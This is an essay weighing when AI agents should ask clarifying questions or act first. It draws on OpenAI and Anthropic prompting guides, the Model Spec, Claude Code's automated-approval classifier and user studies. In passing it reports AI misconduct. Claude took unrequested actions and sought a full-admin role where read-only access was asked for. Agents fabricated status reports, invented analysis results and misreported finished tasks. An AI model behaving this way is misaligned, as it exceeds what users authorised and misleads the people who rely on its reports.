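*Using GPT-6* also includes a sample that tells the model to hold its clarifying questions until it has done the work that the user has already authorised and that makes the proposed action "concrete and reviewable". For instance, a model asked to publish a website should prepare everything first, so that only the user's approval remains. OpenAI's reason is that early questions delay work the model could already do.

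Suppose the manager writes, "Help me tell the board what's going on with sales in the north." The agent reads the file, takes "sales" to mean units, draws the chart, writes a recovery plan and drafts an email to the board. It then asks the manager only whether to send the email. The agent has already decided what the question is (how many units were sold) and what counts as an answer (a description and a plan). The manager is left to judge the result from a draft that shows only one reading of the request.

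The manager can reject the draft, and a concrete draft sometimes exposes a misunderstanding that an abstract question would not. But to reject it for the right reason, the manager has to notice that "sales" could mean two things, which a question at the start would have made clear.

A finished result also contains more than one guess, and a user who approves it accepts them all at once. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls the gaps between a user's instructions and the situation the agent meets "unknowns", and explains that Claude fills each one with its best guess at what the user wants. Longer tasks contain more of these gaps. If an agent meets 20 of them and has an independent 95% chance of guessing each one correctly, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

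The GPT-5 sample told the model to document its assumptions, but OpenAI's GPT-6 samples for encouraging action do not. A developer who used only those samples would rely on the model to mention its assumptions unprompted. Another GPT-6 sample, meant to reduce stock phrasing, tells the model not to contrast its answer with an alternative the user never raised. A model that followed this strictly might leave out a clarification such as "this counts units, not revenue". This is an inference from the wording, and OpenAI reports no test of it.

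A year earlier, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had told GPT-5 to act before seeking approval. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 guide, Cursor found that the model sometimes stopped to ask for clarification or next steps, which caused friction in long tasks. Cursor therefore explained in its prompt that the editor shows users code edits as proposals they can reject. It told the model to attempt a plan and then ask whether the user accepts the changes, and almost never to ask beforehand whether to proceed.

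This suits small edits that a programmer can read and undo. But Cursor also found that the model's status updates and summaries interrupted users, so it set the model to write less outside the code. Those messages are a natural place to state assumptions, so a developer who shortens them needs to make sure they still include the assumptions.

### Requests that could be questions or instructions

People often phrase an instruction as a question. Anthropic warns developers that if a user types "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest changes, even when the user wanted Claude to make them. It recommends explicit instructions, such as "Change this function to improve its performance."

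OpenAI's GPT-6 guide deals with the same problem by changing how the model reads the request. One sample tells the model to treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work when they signal a request for action. It also tells the model not to stop after proposing a plan or offering to continue. This would help users who find it tedious to say "yes, go ahead". But a programmer who asked for suggestions to choose from could lose that choice if the model misjudged the phrase.

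Anthropic offers developers a pair of opposite prompts for this, `default_to_action` and `do_not_act_before_instructions`. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to its June 2026 model, adds a third sample for when a user is asking a question, describing a problem or thinking out loud. It was needed because Claude Fable 5 occasionally took actions nobody had requested, such as drafting an email. Going by their wording, the three prompts would treat "What's going on with sales in the north?" roughly as follows:

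| Sample prompt | Instruction | Likely reply to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| `default_to_action` | Infer the most useful likely action and proceed | A chart and perhaps a saved recovery plan |
| `do_not_act_before_instructions` | When intent is ambiguous, give information, research and recommendations | An analysis that might still recommend a recovery plan |
| Claude Fable 5 sample | Report the findings and stop | An analysis with no plan |

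The Claude Fable 5 sample deals best with the unrequested plan. But none of the three samples tells Claude to ask which measure the manager meant, and Claude could answer "Northern sales down 10%" under any of them. They control whether Claude changes anything, but leave it to choose what the question means. `default_to_action` does tell Claude to look up missing details with its tools instead of guessing, which works for finding a file but not for knowing what the manager meant.

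Anthropic gives different advice for agents that run unattended. In its sample instructions, it tells Claude Fable 5 that the user is not watching and cannot answer, so asking a question will block the work. The model should proceed with reversible actions that follow from the request. Before finishing, it should check whether its last paragraph is a plan, an analysis, a question or a promise, and if so, do that work immediately. A developer who combined this with the instruction to report findings and stop would give the model conflicting advice about the manager's question, which an analysis would fully answer.

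### What the user reads at the end

If the user has no say until the work is finished, the final report has to show what the agent decided along the way. Anthropic's sample instruction for Claude Fable 5 treats the report as the user's first look at the work. Under this instruction, the report should begin with the outcome, then give the one or two things the agent needs from the user, and avoid shorthand the agent developed while working. This would make the report easier to follow, but the instruction doesn't specifically require the agent to state its assumptions. Another sample instruction, meant to prevent overplanning, is not to describe options the agent won't pursue, which might discourage it from mentioning an alternative such as revenue.

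Anthropic also suggests having the model check each claim about its progress against the results its tools returned. In the company's testing, this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The check would not catch the wrong measure of sales, because the tool did return a 10% fall in units.

Later models brought different problems. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, that model writes fewer updates during long runs than Claude Fable 5, and its final message may cover only the last step. A user who reads only that message could miss a choice the model made in the first few minutes. Anthropic lists approvals, final reports and "caution that builds up" among the differences between Claude Fable 5.2 and earlier models. It also warns that Claude Fable 5.2 may start using tools without saying what it is about to do, and advises developers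 to ask for an opening line and regular updates. The opening line is more useful than later updates for catching a misreading, because the user can object before the agent builds on it.

### The behaviour developers say they want

Both companies also publish general principles for their models. In its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should first try to fill gaps from context or trusted sources. Unless a mistake would be too costly or the task is too unclear, it should typically attempt the request and say what further information would help. OpenAI illustrates the balance with examples:

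| Request | What OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Name popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite correction |
| Name the players on "the giants" | Ask which of three teams, unless the context shows which |
| Help write a Valentine's card to a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Translate code, giving only code in reply | Translate it, and state the assumed environment in a code comment |

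OpenAI counts it as a violation for a model to ask which Rochester the user meant, but also to guess which Giants team. Both names are ambiguous, so ambiguity alone doesn't determine whether the model should ask. One plausible difference is that Rochester, New York, is a much likelier guess than any one of the teams. An assistant can state an assumption even when the developer has forbidden it to write anything but code, as in the code example.

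By these standards, "Northern sales down 10%" is a poor reply, because "sales" is likely to mean either units or revenue and the assistant didn't say which it had used.

The advice on asking is only a guideline, though, the lowest of the document's five levels of authority. Developers and users can override a guideline, even implicitly, so the *Model Spec* allows a company to tell its product never to ask.

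Developers cannot override some related rules, which are at the highest level, root. One requires an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand. That scope should settle the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to arrange a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists the dates, the hotel's location, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections.

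The user in that example sees the framing before the assistant acts on it. Under the GPT-6 sample, an agent could instead find the flights and hotel first and ask for approval just before paying. The user decides before any payment in both cases, but only in the first can they correct the framing before the agent has done work based on it. The root rule doesn't require a conversation like this every time, because a product's design can also define the scope, for instance with a setting that applies code changes automatically.

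The *Model Spec* describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match it. The version quoted here dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI's summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates, in its *Model Release Notes*, mention no change to the guideline on asking, though both refer to other small edits.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) similarly says that the model should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Answering "can you explain the fall in sales?" with "yes" would be too literal, and adding a five-step recovery plan would probably be too liberal. This principle helps the model decide how much to do, but it helps less in choosing between units and revenue, because both are ordinary readings of "sales".

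### Why developers discourage questions

The most practical reason is that nobody may be there to answer. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as able to complete work that takes several days. An agent that stops at 6 p.m. to ask a question the user sees at 8 a.m. the next morning loses 14 hours. This is a strong reason not to stop in the middle of a task, but a weaker reason not to ask before the user leaves. Anthropic recommends giving Claude Fable 5 a hard task and having it define the scope and ask clarifying questions before it starts.

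Developers also believe that users want speed. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of one of its models after observing that users preferred faster responses. When it introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking that March, it promised results "with less back and forth". People can judge speed immediately but may not notice a misreading until later, so neither example shows that users would prefer a quick answer to the wrong question.

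Companies also advertise their models' ability to work from a vague request. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* tells people that they can start with "as little as an idea", because they won't always know what they are trying to accomplish. In its example, a user shares a news announcement and asks what it changes for their organisation. As the user begins to form a strategy, Claude builds a plan to produce the materials. A product advertised this way would be less appealing if it answered every vague request with a list of questions.

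Both companies have tried to involve the user without stopping the work. GPT-5.4 Thinking can show its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it as it works, and GPT-6 Astra by default tends to ask questions while it continues working. These features reduce delays, but they help only users who are watching.

### Automated approval in Claude Code

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier reviews each action in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would get the same default on those plans.

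The company wanted to interrupt users less, and it had evidence that the interruptions were not protecting them well. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% of those shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the decline fits a warning in the *Model Spec* that too many confirmation requests can teach people to approve everything.

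The manager's approval to run a script never covered the script's interpretation of "sales", so having a classifier give that approval instead removes very little protection against misinterpretation.

The classifier sometimes compares an action with the request. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. But "read-only" set a clear limit. Counting units does not conflict with a request about sales, so the classifier would have no mismatch to catch.

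Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Anthropic doesn't report why, and many users may have understood the plan's aim but disliked the technical approach. A plan does at least let the user see how the agent has understood the task, which a request to run one command rarely does.

Automated approval could still affect interpretation indirectly. Anthropic promotes it as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption, and with longer runs, users have fewer occasions to look at unfinished work and notice that the agent has misunderstood them. Anthropic also reports that users on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted automated approval propose about 25% more code changes, but that figure measures output, and those users may have been more productive anyway.

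## When is it better to act than to ask?

An assistant should act first when its guess is probably right, a mistake is easy to fix, and the user will notice a wrong guess. Many everyday requests meet all three conditions. The case for acting fails when the user can't tell from the result that the assistant chose between interpretations, because the user then won't know to correct a wrong one.

### The case for acting

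Suppose 100 people ask for a pancake recipe, and 90 of them want thick American pancakes. If the assistant asks which kind they mean, all 100 have to reply. If it gives the American recipe, 90 people have what they need and ten type "thin ones, please". Those ten write no more than they would have written to answer the question. Acting therefore saves 90 replies, and the only drawback is the time ten people take to see that the recipe is wrong.

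A question can also fail to produce a useful answer. The user may be away, or may not know what they want until they see it. The assistant may ask about something it could have worked out itself, as most agents in *Ambig-DS* did when their instructions merely allowed a question. The Minecraft builders in Madge and colleagues' study mostly guessed first and then asked "like that?", which worked well for them.

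The builders and the pancake eaters could all see a wrong guess at once. The manager who receives "Northern sales down 10%" can't.

### Putting a price on a question

Software designers faced this choice long before language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, depending on which had the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

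For example, a designer might score the outcomes from 0 to 1 like this:

| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If the user wants the appointment with probability p, acting has an expected utility of p, asking 0.6 + 0.3p, and doing nothing 0.8 − 0.4p. LookOut should do nothing when p is below about 29%, ask between 29% and 86%, and act above that. These thresholds depend on the situation. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of the user's work, so the designer might score that outcome 0.3 instead of 0. LookOut should then act when p is above 75%.

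LookOut also made its mistakes easy to see. It put its guess in the date and time fields of an appointment, which the user could edit before saving. If it couldn't identify a specific time, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends that programs in general do less when unsure, but do it correctly.

LookOut had to decide whether the user wanted one particular service. A chat assistant usually has to choose among many interpretations of a request, and it can ask many questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models. For each possible question, the model estimates how good its best action would be once it had the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. It then subtracts the value of the best action it could take now. The difference is the value of the information, and the model asks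 only if this exceeds the burden of answering for the user.

A fixed confidence threshold for asking doesn't account for what is at stake. In one test by Dong and colleagues, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. If the user's answer to a question would raise the model's chance of being right from 70% to 90%, that answer adds an expected 0.2 points for the animal and 2 points for the diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.5 points per question, the model should ask only about the diagnosis. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty.

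*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) describes a related method that picks questions by how much uncertainty they remove. In its example, a user requests a function that searches for an item in a list. The function could return true or false, the item's position, or every position where it occurs. The method generates several candidate programs and scores each question by how evenly its answers would divide them, minus a penalty for asking. This works well for finding out what the user wants, but it doesn't account for how much the difference matters. Asking whether a chart should be blue or green yields one bit of information if the two answers are equally likely, and so does asking whether it should show units or revenue.

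### A worked example

Suppose a request has two readings, with chances of 0.7 and 0.3. A correct result is worth 10 to the user. A wrong result is worth −5 if the user doesn't notice, and 7 if the user notices and the assistant redoes it. A question costs 1 and always settles the matter. These numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on:

| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected value |
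|---|---|---|
| Acts silently, and the user catches no errors | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) | 5.5 |
| Acts and states its assumption, and the user catches half the errors | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−5)) | 7.3 |
| Asks first | 10 − 1 | 9.0 |
| Acts and states its assumption, and the user catches every error | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 | 9.1 |

Acting is slightly better than asking if the user always catches a wrong guess, but much worse if the user catches only half of them. Acting has a value of 5.5 + 3.6d, where d is the share of wrong guesses that the user catches, so it matches asking only when d is about 97%. Stating the assumption helps only by raising d. If the user doesn't read the statement, or doesn't realise that it matters, the value stays at 5.5.

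The 97% is sensitive to the other numbers. The next table changes one of them at a time:

| Change to the example | Errors the user must catch for acting to match asking |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| A redone result is worth 10, as good as a correct one | 78% |
| A question costs 2 | 69% |
| The likelier reading has a 90% chance | 42% |
| A redone result is worth only 6 | Catching every error isn't enough |

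The last row matters most for agents. Redrawing a chart takes seconds, but an agent that has worked for a day on the wrong reading may have to redo most of that work. Asking can then be better even if the user is certain to notice the mistake at the end. But if a question would hold up an unattended agent overnight, the figure for asking may be far higher than 2, which favours acting.

The choice also depends on the model's estimate of how likely each reading is. An overconfident model that gave the likelier reading a 95% chance instead of 70% would value silent action at 9.25 and would not ask.

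### Counting on the user to correct mistakes

In Dong and colleagues' method, the conversation ends when the model acts, so the user cannot correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for correction. Its program, REVOIR, lists possible readings of a request and gives each a weight. It then compares the value of asking a question with the value of answering now and perhaps answering again after a correction.

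REVOIR was tested on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. Using the small model Llama 3.1 8B and the largest word allowance, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When users could reject an answer and explain what they had meant, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. With the smallest allowance, letting users correct answers halved the number of questions, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

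In a simulated kitchen, an assistant had to cook while respecting preferences such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. This supports the case against routine questioning, at least where a model can estimate which answers would change its plan.

The results with corrections depend on users noticing mistakes. To save computing time, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely reading. If two readings have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate is 30%, which is also the chance that an answer based on the more likely reading is wrong. This amounts to assuming that the user corrects every wrong guess. The assumption is nearly true of the simulated user, which checks each answer against a written statement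 of what the user meant.

In the researchers' own check, people were less strict than the simulated user. Nine volunteers read what the user had meant, then the conversation, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Six of the disputed answers looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. The sample is small, and the simulated user also accepted some answers that the volunteers rejected. But the volunteers had read the intended meaning first, which should have made a mismatch easier to spot.

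### When one action suits every reading

Sometimes the assistant can act without settling the ambiguity. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the assistant list the acceptable actions under each possible reading and act if any action appears on every list. For example, when a group is choosing a flat and one member's preference is unclear, the assistant doesn't need to ask if the same flat is best either way. If each reading has an acceptable action but none is shared, the assistant should ask. If no action meets the requirements, for instance because no flat fits both the budget and the commute, asking about preferences won't help, and the assistant should propose relaxing a requirement.

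The first part of the rule follows from the value of information. If the same action is best whatever the user answers, the answer has no value, so asking is a bad idea if it takes any time or effort. The second part is stricter because it ignores that time and effort. In the worked example, when the user catches every error, acting is still slightly better than asking, even though no single result suits both readings.

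Li, Lin and colleagues tested four models on 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching pairs. Acting was the right choice in half of them. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors were on problems where it should have acted. It failed to act on about 14% of those problems and made the wrong choice on less than 1% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on problems where it should have acted.

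These models could tell when they had to ask or relax a requirement, but were worse at telling when they could go ahead. Most studies of chat assistants report the opposite failure. The problems were logic puzzles that listed every option and explicitly mentioned the missing preference, which may have prompted the models to ask. When the instructions specified the form of the reply and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each reading, accuracy on a subset of the problems rose from 92.6% to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and from 85.7% to 94.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because the models didn't work through the alternatives.

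One sentence can also answer both readings of the manager's question about northern sales by giving the change in units and in revenue, whereas a recovery plan suits only one reading.

Answering every interpretation of a request becomes less attractive as the number of interpretations grows. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked three small models who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. GPT-5.4 mini named the actor in the 1947 film, Claude Haiku 4.5 added the 1994 remake, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed four versions. When Gemini used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, but the scoring didn't penalise length. Reading four versions of a 20-page report would take much more effort than scanning four names.

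### Questions about the wrong thing

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaCUABench* that agents' questions often leave the doubt unresolved, whereas the worked example assumes that a question always resolves it. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite each of 74 web tasks, such as comparing products or booking travel, in the words of four invented people, including an expert and a retired person. Nine models carried out the tasks and could ask these simulated users questions. On average, the models met 69% of the original requirements when given the original instructions and 44% when given a rewritten request.

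The agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were about neither. Some of the questions about stated requirements were reasonable requests for approval, because users had often asked to review an action before the agent took it, but they still didn't fill in anything missing from the request.

Suppose a question in the worked example has only a 24% chance of addressing the real doubt, and the assistant otherwise acts silently on its best guess. Settling the doubt raises the value from 5.5 to 10, a gain of 4.5, so the question gains 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 on average. That is barely more than the penalty of 1 for asking. An assistant that asks poor questions therefore has much less reason to ask.

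Li, Cao and colleagues found that requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. Its completion rate on the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, the rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. In the runs that went from success to failure, the simulated user had answered by inventing a constraint, such as a year for which the website had no data.

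A language model played the users, which weakens the evidence against asking, because real users know their own circumstances and the model had to make them up. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. The agents also made many mistakes that no question would have prevented. In 60% of the runs that scored lower than the original instructions had, the main cause was that the agent tried and failed to meet a requirement the user had stated. Unstated requirements were the sole cause in only 17% of those runs.

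### Learning what you want from a draft

The strongest reason to act first is that people often can't say what they want until they see something. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) divide preferences into three kinds, borrowing from the economics of shopping. People can state some preferences, such as a price limit, as soon as someone asks. They discover others by looking at examples, and a third kind only after an explanation. A new hiker may not know that the depth of a boot's tread affects which ground is safe to walk on, so asking which depth they want is pointless.

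Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten of its features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. After seeing examples, people stated a preference 85% of the time, and after an explanation, 75%. A question alone often wasn't enough for them to state one. The researchers counted any preference people wrote down, so the study doesn't show that they would have kept to it when buying.

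People can also describe their own preferences inaccurately. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment in which people's choices between options predicted their preferences better than the instructions they wrote for an AI. As few as two choices predicted as well as the written instructions, yet people often picked the less accurate method. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people ranked urgency as the main reason they would want an AI to draft a message, but the effort of writing it mattered far more. A system built on people's stated reasons did worse than simple baselines that ignored those reasons.

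A draft can be a way of asking. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that an AI should choose what kind of rough draft to make according to what is unclear. An outline lets the user remove a theme, and a sample paragraph lets them correct the tone. A user who can't describe the tone they want for a speech can often tell within a sentence that a draft has the wrong one. The same argument supports OpenAI's advice to prepare the result before seeking approval.

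But people can also settle on the first version they see. To prevent this, *Compass vs Railway Tracks* suggests that the AI add comments to the draft noting its doubts and possible alternatives. This design proposal implies that a draft alone may not be enough to make the user think of other options.

### When the draft doesn't show the choice

A draft helps the user only with choices they can see in it. They can see its tone, length, layout and colour, but they may not be able to see which measure a chart uses, and they can almost never see which rows the assistant left out of a calculation.

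Suppose the manager asks how long northern customers wait for their deliveries. Of the 100 orders in the file, 90 arrived after an average of four days, and ten, all placed 30 days ago, haven't arrived. The assistant drops the rows without a delivery date and reports an average wait of four days. The manager can ask for a bigger font or a breakdown by month, but nothing in the draft suggests that the ten worst cases are missing. If the assistant had included the 30 days those ten customers had already waited, the average would have been 6.6 days and rising.

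More drafts like this wouldn't help, because each would leave out the same ten orders. The manager needs to know that there was a choice and what difference it makes. In Saracay and colleagues' terms, this preference calls for an explanation, so just asking "Should I exclude rows with missing dates?" might not help much either. The manager would have enough information to answer "Ten orders haven't arrived yet; should I count them?"

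At delivery, the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* rated as "done" 56% of the failed tasks that involved taking an action. After they saw what had changed on the website, this fell to 27%. In some of these runs, the agent had stopped early because the user had asked it to, so "done" was a fair description. In others, the agent's final message misreported what had happened, and the user could check it only against the browser tabs left open.

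The choice between units and revenue is easier to settle with a question, because a manager with revenue targets can answer immediately, without seeing a chart. If the assistant charts units instead, the manager may not notice. For a speech, a draft may teach the user more than any question, and the user will probably notice a wrong guess. The assistant therefore has most reason to ask when the user already knows the answer but couldn't tell from the result that the assistant had guessed wrong.

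## Do users still judge what a finished result means?

Users do judge finished results, but the available studies mostly show them checking whether a result is accurate and usable. There is much less evidence that they ask what else their question could have meant. The argument that a finished result hides the user's interpretive role has four steps:

1. The result depends on framing choices.
2. The assistant doesn't show the user those choices.
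3. The user judges the result by how finished and plausible it looks.
4. The user therefore accepts an interpretation without having chosen it.

Experiments show clearly that results depend on framing, and tests show that research and data-science agents often don't state their choices. The evidence on how users judge results is mixed. The conclusion that acting without asking hides the user's part in interpreting a result is mostly an inference, because researchers have studied the steps behind it separately and with different people.

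In the sales example, the chart is tidy and a 10% fall is believable, so the manager starts on the recovery plan even though revenue rose. The manager could catch a miscount by adding up the units column, but the count is right, and checking it won't reveal that sales could have been measured by revenue instead. After a year of such charts, the manager might also stop asking what "sales" ought to mean, or get worse at deciding.

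Missing an error, not knowing that a choice existed and losing the skill of framing are different losses that need separate evidence. A quiz with right answers can show that people miss errors, but not that they overlook choices. To show that a skill has declined, researchers would have to measure it more than once.

### Sound analyses that disagree

Analysts can reach opposite conclusions even when told exactly what to measure. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate. The agents then cleaned the data, chose variables and fitted statistical models on their own. The study comprised 4,946 runs, using agents built on four models, and covered three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI help makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch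 more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. An AI auditor read the record of each run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results.

Among the 3,303 runs that passed, some found that television news had a positive effect and others a negative one. The agents had adjusted for different numbers of other factors, used different regression methods and pooled the survey years differently. Human researchers disagree in the same way. In an earlier project that Bertran and colleagues cite, 20 of the 29 teams that analysed the football data found significant evidence of bias and the other nine did not.

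How the researchers presented the hypothesis also affected the agents' conclusions. Calling it plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents openly encouraged to look for a supporting analysis were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to report support than agents told the hypothesis was implausible, depending on the dataset. Auditing reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Few users would give such a blunt instruction, though some might ask an assistant to "find evidence that the campaign worked".

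A patient's account of an illness can have a similar effect. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who varied whether family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, playing them down shifted the advice, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

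Bertran and colleagues' results could overstate or understate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers set the models to produce varied output, which would increase disagreement. But they also specified the quantity to estimate, which ordinary requests often leave open. This ruled out the largest disagreements, such as whether to measure trading volume in dollars or shares.

Some choices don't matter. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written specification from the football project, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. The choices the team hadn't written down did not change the conclusion, so a reader didn't need to know about them.

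### Choices that readers pass over

A user may not recognise a choice as one even when the assistant describes it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) provides the closest evidence. The researchers asked ten marketing and sales professionals, none with professional experience of programming or data science, to find shortcomings in eight analyses of an invented company's sales. Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, wrote the code and explained it in plain language. The researchers corrected any explanations that did not describe the code faithfully and fully.

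Virk and Liu encouraged participants to be critical. They warned them in each task that the AI often makes mistakes, had them restate the method in their own words, and offered the three best a $6 bonus on top of $8. Even so, only one person noticed many of the flaws, and nobody noticed some that could have led to a bad decision. Lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Most participants didn't notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays, and noticing that takes knowledge of marketing rather than statistics. Participants were also better at spotting faulty steps than missing ones.

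One task asked the AI to maximise sales by adjusting factors such as advertising "within reasonable ranges". The AI took "reasonable" to mean the ranges the company had already tried. None of the ten participants objected, although spending more on advertising than before is an obvious option. The AI's reading was more a framing choice than an error. It is defensible, since the data don't cover higher spending, but a marketing director might well have wanted to consider spending more.

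This is the best evidence that people overlook choices even when they can read about them, but it isn't conclusive. Virk and Liu could count only written objections, so they could have missed participants who noticed the limit and thought it sensible. The participants also had no stake in the invented company. A real marketing director who had just won a larger budget would be more likely to notice that the analysis ruled out spending it.

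Virk and Liu then tried to make the choices more visible. Eighteen new participants each read four analyses set out in clear steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine participants noticed this when they read the clear steps alone, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Only four of nine noticed it when the steps also listed alternatives.

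On four of the other tasks, however, participants found the most flaws when they saw alternatives, though not flaws that the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may prompt people to think harder in general. With nine people in each group and new analyses in the second survey, any of these differences could be due to chance. Many of the alternatives were technical, such as a different measure of prediction error, and a marketer may not know how changing that measure would affect the decision.

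Professional analysts have more ways to check. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) recorded 52 attempts to verify an AI's work, 39 of which involved errors. Some analysts focused on what the AI had done, and others on whether the data made sense. Reading the procedure can reveal a framing choice, because the code has to name the column it uses. Looking for odd figures is less likely to reveal one, because a defensible measure usually produces sensible figures.

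### When a result looks finished

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool, with 8,621 in which it did not. All came from one week in January 2026, and a Claude model classified what the users did. The table shows how much more or less common each behaviour was in conversations with an artifact:

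| What the user did | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |

Users who wanted an artifact did more to set the question and the standard for an answer, but they did less, at least visibly, to judge the result. The drop in judging is small, at three to five fewer conversations in every hundred. It is still surprising, because conversations with artifacts involved more refining, and across the whole sample, users who refined their work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning.

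Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It also suggests that accuracy may matter less in tasks such as designing an interface, or that users may test code or show a draft to a colleague outside the conversation. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample also includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out users who took the first result and left, the group most relevant to the argument.

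In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a fuller answer from the effect of the task. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional assistant answered half of the questions correctly and half wrongly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

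| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

(Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

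Adding an explanation made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong, and much less likely to want to ask anything further. The drop in follow-up questions is weaker evidence that full answers discourage scrutiny than it seems, because an explanation already answers the "why?" that someone who reads only "No" may want to ask.

The participants also judged by more than appearance. They relied less on the three explanations, out of 12 for wrong answers, that contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Sources also reduced agreement with wrong answers, although participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

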